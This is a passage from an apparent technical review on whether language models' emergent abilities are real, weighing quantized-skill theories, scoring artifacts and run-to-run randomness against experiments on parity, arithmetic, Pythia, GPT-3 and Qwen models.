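The same effect appears without any power law. Suppose the chance that a model has a given skill follows a logistic curve,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-x_k)/w}},$$

where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the computing power used in training, *x*ₖ is the skill's threshold and the width *w* is 0.05. This chance climbs from 10% to 90% while computing power grows by a factor of only 1.7. Now spread the thresholds of 1,000 such skills evenly over six powers of ten. The average rises by about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and needs almost five powers of ten to get from 10% to 90%. At any moment in between, only about 37 of the 1,000 skills are partway up their own curves.

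The slope is gentle because there are many thresholds and they are spread out. With only six skills, one for each power of ten, the average would rise in steps of 17 points. If 200 of the 1,000 skills shared a threshold, the average would jump by 20 points there. The smooth losses that researchers measure therefore rule out very large groups of skills switching on together. They do not rule out small groups of connected skills, so they cannot show whether skills are locally organized.

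In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a real network on 64 separate tasks, which it learned at different times. Averaging the loss across tasks made learning look more gradual, as the drop in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median task.

GPT-3's addition seems to improve much less abruptly with size than the skills in the example. A logistic curve drawn through the scores of the two largest models rises from 10% to 90% over about a 20-fold increase in size. If skills appear as abruptly as the theory assumes, three-digit addition probably depends on several of them.

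### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data in which they knew every skill. The network receives 100 random bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, without being told which three. The task has 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and another 500 bits indicate the version. The frequencies of the versions follow a power law with *a* = 0.4, so the most common version appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

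They trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer and, separately, varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each version, the loss stayed high up to a certain scale and fell to almost nothing beyond it. The loss generally fell at smaller scales for the more common versions, and the average loss over all 500 versions followed a power law. The theory's mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law in a trained network.

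However, parity suits the theory unusually well. Someone who knows two of the three bits can do no better than guess, so there is little room for partial progress, whereas language may allow more. Even for parity, the measured exponents differed from the predicted ones. The theory predicts that the time to learn a task is inversely proportional to its frequency, which gives an exponent of 0.29 for training steps when *a* = 0.4. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45, because the networks learned rare tasks faster than expected.

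### Why a single skill arrives suddenly

The quantization model assumes that learning is abrupt. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it for the same parity tasks. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, much as a signal in a neural network passes through a weight in one layer and then a weight in the next. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other. While both are close to zero, neither can move much. As they grow they speed each other up, until the skill is nearly complete and there is little error left to correct. As a fraction of its full value, the strength of skill *k* at time *t* is

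$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{r_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-c\,p_k t}},$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the training settings. This is a logistic curve again, but now it follows from the way the model learns. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, it takes less than twice as long to reach 90% as it takes to reach 10%.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this with a single-layer model in which each skill has only one adjustable number. That model learns fastest at the start and then slows down, so it takes about 22 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 10%. Two layers are thus enough to make learning look sudden, even when the skills are not connected.

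Nam, Fonseca and colleagues also used the solvable model to predict when skills would appear. They fitted one constant to a two-layer network learning a single parity task, then used it to predict when a similar network would learn each of five tasks. The skills began to appear at about the predicted times, though the network took longer than predicted to perfect them. The same approach worked for the amount of training data, where a network needed roughly 800 examples of each task. It was less reliable for network size, because networks sometimes used their few neurons for a rare task instead of a more common one. The model predicted these jumps before they happened, but the predictions rely on known task frequencies and on tasks that do not interact. The model can represent only skills whose effects add up.

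### Unrelated skills that wait for each other

Learning one skill can affect when a network learns another, even if the two have nothing in common. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The quantization model implies that the rare task should take ten times as long to learn. The rare task took about twice as long, and the network began to improve quickly on it only after it had learned the common one.

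The cause is Adam, the widely used training method that decides how far to move each parameter. In its simplest form, it moves every parameter by the same small amount, up or down, depending on which direction would reduce the total error. Until the network learns the common skill, that skill determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned it, the rare skill determines them instead. If every skill is far rarer than the one before, the network learns them one after another, and each takes about the same time.

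If each skill takes the same time to learn, the predicted scaling exponent for training steps is *a* rather than *a*/(*a*+1). This would help explain why Michaud and colleagues measured a higher value than they expected. In Liu and colleagues' parity experiments, the best training settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

Large language models pose a similar problem for the original theory. Hoffmann and colleagues' published fit had an exponent of about 0.34 for size, from which the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But a later replication, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that a data exponent of 0.37 fits the same data better, and in the quantization model the data exponent can never exceed the size exponent. These results are compatible with the basic idea that many small steps add up to a smooth curve. But they mean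 that a forecaster cannot predict when a skill will arrive from its frequency alone, since the timing also depends on the training method and on what else the model has yet to learn.

### Looking for the skills in ordinary text

Ordinary text isn't labeled with the skills needed to predict it, so Michaud and colleagues had to look for them indirectly. They ran Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on about 10 million tokens and recorded the loss on each one. The loss dropped at a single model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token *monogenic* if predicting it depends on one skill and *polygenic* if it depends on many.

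These curves are weak evidence for the theory. Enough small steps can approximate any smoothly falling curve, so a token whose curve falls gradually is compatible with hidden skills but is not evidence for them. The sharp drops are more suggestive, but some may be noise, since there was only one training run at each size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they grant that treating learning as gradual might be simpler.

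They also tried to count the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and for each one calculated the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model uses the same internal mechanism to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

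If each group is a skill, the sizes of the groups should follow the power law. On a plot of size against rank with logarithmic scales, the groups had a slope of −1.24, and the measured loss of the Pythia models implied a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two agree within the margin of error, but that margin is wide enough to include very different predictions. A slope of −1.24 means that *a* is 0.24, so a model with ten times the parameters would have 42% less excess loss. With the *a* of 0.083 that they measured from the loss, it would have 17% less. The method was also off by 0.3 on the parity tasks, where it gave −1.1 and the true slope was −1.4.

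### Splitting the loss by direction

The loss on a polygenic token is hard to interpret because it averages over skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore split the loss twice, first by example and then by the direction in which training moves the model's weights.

Training can move millions of weights at once, and each movement is the sum of movements in many directions. At regular points in training, Kangaslahti and colleagues picked out the directions along which the loss curved most sharply. For each example and direction, they estimated how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction by multiplying the slope of the example's loss by the distance moved, then adding a correction for curvature. Summing these changes over time gives a learning curve for each example in each direction. They then grouped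 examples whose curves changed at the same time.

They tried this on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, using 1,250 test sums with 5,000 answer digits. When they grouped the digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected each digit's position in the answer but not the skill of carrying a 1. Only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry. After they split the loss by direction, the best group had 97%. Carrying was clearly visible in the loss along particular directions, but hard to see in the loss on individual digits, let alone in the average over all of them. GPT-3 also often got this step wrong.

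More than a third of the groups found by direction had their breakthrough after the model's overall loss had leveled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped acquiring skills.

A second small model, trained on English Wikipedia, produced groups that corresponded to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These results support the claim that smooth curves conceal sudden changes, but it is less clear that they show the skills are independent. Along one direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases such as items in a list, so the same change in the weights helped one kind of prediction and hurt another. A direction may also mix several concepts instead of corresponding to one skill. Kangaslahti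 and colleagues have used the method only on small models, because it requires a lot of computation and frequent snapshots of the model during training.

### Where independence strains

The derivation of the power law assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, but most tokens in the Pythia experiment seemed to depend on several. This affects the derivation little if each skill improves a prediction by a separate amount, because the token's loss then falls in several small steps and the sum over all tokens is still smooth. A task improves gradually if its skills are spread widely along the sequence, and suddenly if they are close together.

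Often, though, the value of one skill depends on whether the model has another. In one of Minniti and colleagues' experiments, each answer combined two parities, and was 0 if both parities were 1 and otherwise 1. A network that can compute only one of the parities can determine the answer half the time, when that parity is 0, and has to guess otherwise. On one of these tasks, the loss fell to almost exactly the level this implies, paused there, and dropped sharply when the network learned the second parity. The second skill helped on this task only when the first did not determine the answer, so the two contributions cannot be calculated separately.

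Skills depend on each other more strongly when a model cannot learn one until it has learned another, as Nayak and Varshney assume in their theory of skill levels. The quantization model leaves out this kind of dependence. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) name the assumption that skills are independent as one of the model's main limitations, and report that networks learned a combined parity task only when they also trained on its components.

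The order in which language models acquire abilities does not settle whether skills build on one another or are learned independently. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed models of up to 13 billion parameters through training and tested them on simple tasks and on combinations of those tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination appeared no earlier than its components. We would expect this if skills build on one another, but also if a model learned the components independently and could do the combination as soon as it had both. The other 22 cases don't fit either account well, although a model may sometimes have found another way to do the combined task.

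Minniti and colleagues show mathematically that independent skills and skills with prerequisites can produce the same scaling law, so the shape of the loss curve is not enough to distinguish between them. They consider skills arranged in layers, with basic skills at the bottom and specialized skills that depend on them further up. Higher layers contain more skills, but each is needed less often in text. If the frequency falls fast enough compared with the growth in the number of skills, the *k*-th skill again has a frequency proportional to *k*^−(*a*+1), and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. In networks trained on artificial tasks built this way, the exponents for network size were within 6% of the prediction, while those for data were off by as much as 27%. Minniti and colleagues have not tested this on natural language.

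## The case that jumps come from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump comes from the scoring rather than from inside the model, where both explanations so far place it. In their account, a model's answers improve smoothly with size, but the improvement looks sudden when researchers choose a score that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

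### From tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer is *k* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. *Exact-match scoring* marks an answer right only if every part of it is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. If ℓ is the loss on each of these tokens, then *p* = e^(−ℓ), so

$$\text{exact-match score} \approx p^k = e^{-k\ell}.$$

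For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (*p*) | Loss per token (ℓ) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the model goes from failing nine times in ten to succeeding more than half the time, but it makes only 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly *k*(1 − *p*), so it changes in proportion to the error rate.

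A score can also hide progress when the answer is a single choice. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle. If the height of the athlete's jumps has a standard deviation of 5 centimeters, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from 2% to 98% as the average height rises from 90 to 110 centimeters.

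Small tests make gradual improvement look more sudden. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums and appearing unable to add at all. The third factor Schaeffer and colleagues name is that researchers test too few large models to see how performance rises with scale.

The formula fits GPT-3's three-digit addition scores well. For the score to rise from 8% to 80%, the loss per token must fall by a factor of about 11, whatever the value of *k*. Model size grew by a factor of 13 between the two scores, so a power law through these points has an exponent of about 0.93. The same curve predicts a score of 0.9% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and models of that size and below did score under 1%, so these results don't require a break in the trend.

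But an exponent of 0.93 is very steep. The loss on these digits nearly halves whenever the model doubles in size, while the size term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with its exponent of 0.34, falls by only about a fifth. At that slower rate, a rise from 10% to 90% in exact-match score would take a model almost 9,000 times larger. Harsh scoring can explain why the curve looks flat and then steep, but not why arithmetic improves so much faster than prediction in general.

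### Rescoring, surveying and manufacturing jumps

In the first of three tests of their argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to the four GPT-3-family models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Under exact-match scoring, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as *p*^*k* predicts.

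The result about length is the most persuasive, because the formula predicted a particular pattern that might not have appeared. The evidence for smoothness is weaker because it comes from four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. It could have missed large changes in performance within that 26-fold gap.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If jumps come from the models themselves, they should show up under any reasonable measure. For each combination of task, measure and model family, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of scores by the typical change from one model size to the next, which gives a high number when one step is much bigger than the others. At most 5 of the 39 measures showed possible jumps. In a list of jumps that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% involved just two measures: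 exact match and *multiple-choice grade*, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is weaker evidence if BIG-Bench uses those two measures often, because most of the jumps would then involve them anyway.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this more directly with LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs on BIG-Bench were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also warn that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, measure and model family that chance alone might produce a few jumps. Their figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations, though the paper says roughly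 a million.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One kind of network compressed small photographs and reconstructed them, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. The same happened with networks that classified handwritten characters when the networks got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring method can create a jump even when the underlying error has none, but they can't show that this happened in any given language model.

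The paper says that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in it should be read as denying that language models can have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in a 2023 news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That is a claim about forecasting, and none of the three tests made a forecast about a larger language model.

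### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict

A year later, several of the same researchers studied why such forecasts are difficult, using five families of language models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed the computing power used to train it, and repeated this at each stage of turning the model's raw probabilities into a final score.

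1. The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is the loss on one answer to one question, not an average over a whole body of text. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, it had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions.
2. Converting the logarithm into an ordinary probability changes nothing about which model ranks above which, so the rank correlations stay the same.
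3. The scorer then discards everything the model might have said other than the listed options, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Now only about 40% of the questions have a correlation above 0.75.
4. Finally, the scorer marks the model right if the correct option has the highest probability. This weakens the correlation again. Using the Brier score at this stage instead makes little difference to it, in either direction.

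Performance becomes harder to predict at the third stage because the wrong options enter the calculation there. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model is right if the other three options get 0.2 each but wrong if one of them gets the remaining 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

A model can get better at predicting the right answer and still score lower. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a raw probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.015, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the score falls from 1 to 0. Larger models tend to put more probability on both the right and wrong options, presumably because they have learned what a plausible answer looks like. But for any given probability on the correct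 option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations do not cancel out over a large benchmark the way the collisions of Weaver's billiard balls do. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close enough to compete with the correct answer, so a shift in one direction does not offset a shift in the other. The average probability of wrong options across many questions therefore reveals little about any single question. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

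The finding about the Brier score also complicates the earlier paper's claim that improvement under such measures is both smooth and predictable. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. In the example with four options, the score is 0.48 when that probability is spread evenly and 0.72 when it is all on one wrong option. A measure can therefore remove the appearance of a jump without making individual results easier to predict.

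### Smooth in hindsight

Jason Wei, first author on the paper that defined emergent abilities, replied to the scoring argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepted that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under softer measures, and said such measures would be very valuable if they let researchers predict the exact-match score. But Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they did. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance, but the improvement in loss did not let the researchers predict when the scores would rise.

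Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to tell in advance which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in Li's view the abilities are still unpredictable. A researcher who already has the large model's results can try several measures and keep the one that gives a smooth curve. Someone making a forecast has to choose the measure first, extend its curve to a model that nobody has trained, and then convert the result into the score that matters, and an error at any step carries through to the predicted score.

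The 2024 paper concedes part of this. Although results for whole model families were available, it reports no *backtesting*, which means hiding the results of the largest models and trying to predict them from the rest. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They fitted curves to smaller or less-trained models from the Pythia family and predicted how often the model trained with the most computation, which has 12 billion parameters, would solve school math problems. For single attempts, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth as much computation. The typical error was then about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate. If the true rate were 2%, such a forecast would fall between 1.4% and 3%.

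They also tried a curve that relates the success rate to the probability a model gives to a reference solution. Its constants were stable even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power, although its predictions were about as accurate as the others'. To use it for a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability. This partly answers Wei's question, but a smooth power law described the success rates of the whole family reasonably well, and predicting an ability that has not yet begun to rise would be a harder test.

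### One formula, two interpretations

Wei also objects that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and credit for a near miss would be arbitrary. For example, if the right answer is 400, token edit distance scores 900 above 399 because 900 has one wrong digit and 399 has three, even though 399 is much closer. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences, and the 2024 paper notes the argument that all-or-nothing scores often best reflect real usefulness.

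For many tasks, then, *p*^*k* describes the work itself. A computer program with one wrong instruction may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Windows on Theory makes this point about long chains of reasoning, where a single mistake can make everything after it wrong. If a model gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.95, it completes the chain 0.6% of the time. At 0.99, it completes the chain 37% of the time, so a user who needs the finished result gains an ability that was practically absent before. The post adds that we often do not know how to break a task into simpler parts until we have solved it. In that case nobody can measure *p* in advance, even if it is improving smoothly.

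The same formula appears in the theory that skills combine, where Nayak and Varshney give *S*^*m* as a lower bound on accuracy. The exponent there counts the skills a task requires, while in the scoring argument it counts the tokens a grader checks. Both explanations can produce a steep curve, so a steep curve doesn't show which is correct. Both could also be true, because a model may acquire the parts of a task gradually while its ability to do the whole task rises steeply. Larger networks may succeed because they are more likely to have every skill a task needs, a hypothesis that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves call "very interesting".

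The formula leaves out how the errors are arranged. It assumes they are independent, which is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, though it was close enough to reproduce the general pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. Suppose answers are ten tokens long and 90% of the tokens are correct. Independent errors give an exact-match score of 35%. If every answer contains exactly one error, the score is 0%, and if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers, it is 90%. This is a small example of Weaver's organized complexity. The average per token is the same in all three cases, so a forecaster who knows only *p* cannot work out the score.

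### The dispute in 2026

Researchers now widely accept that scoring accounts for some reported jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking the measure first. It also recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. The claim that a jump is real is stronger if it passes all these checks.

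Some jumps remain when the measure changes. Wei points to a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself bends sharply as models grow. Softer scoring also doesn't remove the tipping point in loss that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites from Du and colleagues, or the abrupt switches that *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found in models' probabilities during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, also reports sharp transitions in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The review calls it an open question which changes in behavior reflect a real change in the mechanism.

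Smooth measures of progress on the task itself have improved forecasts. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each token in expert solutions to hard problems, giving extra weight to the more informative tokens. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of the solution well. Combinations of these measurements ranked 18 models on unfamiliar benchmarks with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. Within a training run, they roughly halved the error in predicting later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computing power.

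## The case that jumps are chance differences between training runs

OpenAI trained one model at each size in the GPT-3 family, so nobody knows whether a second 13-billion-parameter model, identical except for its seed, would also have got 8% of the three-digit sums right. If such models can turn out very differently, a jump between two sizes may be partly due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that many jumps arise this way. They retitled the paper *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* when they revised it in February 2026. In their account, some runs near a threshold learn a skill and others fail, with few in between, and the probability of success changes gradually with scale.

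### Two groups and their average

Suppose that a run succeeds with probability *q*, that successful runs score *m* and that failed runs score 0. The average over many runs is then *qm*. If *m* is 90%, the results are:

| Probability of success (*q*) | Average score | Most common score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 0% | 36 points |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0% and 90% equally | 45 points |
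| 0.8 | 72% | 90% | 36 points |

The average climbs steadily while the most common result flips from 0% to 90%, and no run ever scores anything like the average.

Suppose these are three model sizes and a developer trains one model at each. In 64% of cases the plot shows a single leap from 0% to 90%, equally likely at the middle size or the largest. In 20% of cases the score falls somewhere as models grow, and in the remaining 16% it is the same at all three sizes. Two developers using the same recipe could therefore disagree about where the threshold is, or whether there is one. If successful runs instead improve with size, scoring 50%, 70% and 90%, a developer whose three runs all happen to succeed will see steady progress.

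### Counting and adding past the trained length

To measure these probabilities, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on two tasks, using 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60. In the addition task, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. A model does well on these tests only if it has learned a procedure that works at lengths it never trained on.

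Performance on tasks such as adding long numbers varies a lot between training runs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found that models trained with some random seeds added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, while others did much worse.

On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues drew a separate scaling curve for each seed. Seed 93 gave a sudden jump and seed 205 a nearly straight rise, although both used the same data and training settings. Seed 93 isn't special, because the starting weights it produces at one model size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. Each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

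At many model sizes, addition scores fell into a high group and a low group. As models grew, the most common score jumped at one point, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy and the average score among those runs both grew gradually. With 200 seeds per size, chance typically shifts the measured share by less than four percentage points, so noise alone does not explain its gradual rise.

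### The minimum capacity

The rise was gradual with one exception. Among addition models of the same width, those with fewer than three layers all failed on the longer numbers, but at three layers some runs succeeded while others still failed. The same change occurred among models of equal depth once they had two *attention heads* per layer, the components that decide which earlier words to draw on when predicting the next. Zhao and colleagues take this point to be the *minimum capacity*, the smallest size at which a model can learn the task at all. On the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the trained length, but all of them failed at 60 numbers, regardless of width.

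To check how suddenly the split appears, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the scores at each model size and those at the largest size. This distance is based on how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of scores into the other. For addition, it dropped sharply at the minimum capacity and then shrank more gradually. The most common score jumped only later, when success became more likely than failure.

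This account still includes a sudden change in what a model of a given size can possibly learn, but that change occurs well below the size at which most runs succeed. If 5% of runs succeed just above the minimum capacity, a developer who trains one model has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and one who trains three has an 86% chance of seeing them all fail. Either developer might then conclude that the ability needs a much larger model.

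### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then continued training it on different mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, and 20 times for a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and tested the resulting models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test on which Gopher's score had jumped.

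The scores again formed separate groups. Models in the low group had failed to learn the required answer format, a narrower failing than not knowing the answers. Because the reset left most of each model untouched, the experiment shows that chance affects how well a model relearns to answer multiple-choice questions. It provides little evidence on whether chance affects the knowledge a model picks up over a full training run.

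The grammar experiments trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences like this one, a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

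The models also had to copy ordinary statements, and Zhao and colleagues varied how many of these had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn sentence. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), an earlier study of the same task, had found that such sentences push models toward the correct rule. When these sentences made up 10% of the statements, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some runs still scored 0%, and some did even when every statement had a clause in the middle.

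That jump is a problem for the theory, because if the average jumped, the probability of success did too, at least between the mixtures tested. Model size had a different effect. With the share at 90%, three-layer models formed a single group scoring around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%, so the larger models were more consistent but did not all follow the same rule.

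### Two groups under a smooth measure

Exact-match scoring could create two groups of models by turning small differences between them into passes and fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored the counting and addition models with a smooth measure. For each test answer, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the answers.

The researchers used the loss on the worst token because an average over tokens can hide a rare error that makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose the correct answer has 40 digits, and a model gives 39 of them a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.01. Its average loss per digit is 0.125, about the same as for a model that gives every correct digit a probability of 0.88. If both models write the most probable digit each time, the second gets the whole answer right and the first gets it wrong. The loss on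 the worst digit is 4.6 for the first model and 0.13 for the second. This loss also changes smoothly as a model improves, because it has no threshold for success.

The two groups remained, most clearly for addition, while the failing group in the counting task was more spread out. For the Qwen models, measuring the loss on MMLU answers even showed groups among the low scorers that were not visible in accuracy, the opposite of what the scoring explanation predicts. Zhao and colleagues also used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest distribution with only one peak. The *p*-value was below 0.001, so a distribution with one peak would produce results at least this clearly split less than once in a thousand times.

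By contrast, the general training losses of the 80 Qwen restarts formed one smooth group. A developer who looked only at average loss would have thought the runs were nearly the same.

### What decides whether a run succeeds

Larger networks may succeed more often because they have more chances to start with useful weights. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained 50 networks for each combination of network width and training-set size, on parity tasks like those in Michaud and colleagues' experiments. More networks succeeded as either width or training-set size grew. They explain the effect of width as a parallel search, in which a few neurons happen to start with weights that let them learn the right bits from fewer examples.

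If, as a simplification, each neuron independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a start, the probability that a network of *n* neurons has at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 10% for 100 neurons, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in width, so the share of training runs that learn an all-or-nothing skill can rise gradually as networks get wider.

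"Luck" here only means that nobody knows in advance which starting weights will work. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to sort lists of 16 numbers, changing only the starting weights. All of the networks learned to sort such lists, but when the researchers disabled the second attention layer, some kept their full accuracy and others lost nearly all of it. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists. One reason is that the others failed on runs of consecutive numbers, which are rare in short lists and unavoidable in the longest ones. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer a network toward either solution by adjusting the scale of the starting weights in each layer. When they trained networks to make change with coins, the results were more spread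 out and split less cleanly.

### How larger models can score worse

Under this formula, the average score can also fall as models grow. If successful runs improve from 80% to 95% but the probability of success drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the average falls from 72% to 57%. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on the counting task when they widened four-layer models. The average score fell and then recovered, while the average among runs with at least 50% accuracy kept rising. That second average can rise even if no run gets better, because it excludes runs that drop below 50%.

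Large language models also sometimes get worse at a task as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes 11 tasks from a public contest where this happens and proposes four causes. One is that the task contains an easier task that distracts the model from the real one. An easier task could make a training run less likely to succeed at the real one, but nobody can tell whether that happened in these cases without repeated training runs.

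### Where this leaves the rival explanations

Schaeffer and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both think that something changes smoothly beneath a jump. For Schaeffer and colleagues it is each model's error rate, while for Zhao and colleagues it is a probability over many training runs. In the second account, the individual models themselves differ sharply, so a smoother scoring metric would not remove the difference.

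Zhao and colleagues also reject the idea that a skill unlocks at one fixed size for every model. This is compatible with the organized-complexity view, since two networks of the same size might be on opposite sides of a threshold, like Monthus's samples at the same temperature. One would expect a split between success and failure if a skill has several parts that are useless separately, but also if it is a single unit that networks learn abruptly. The split therefore doesn't show whether skills are connected or independent.

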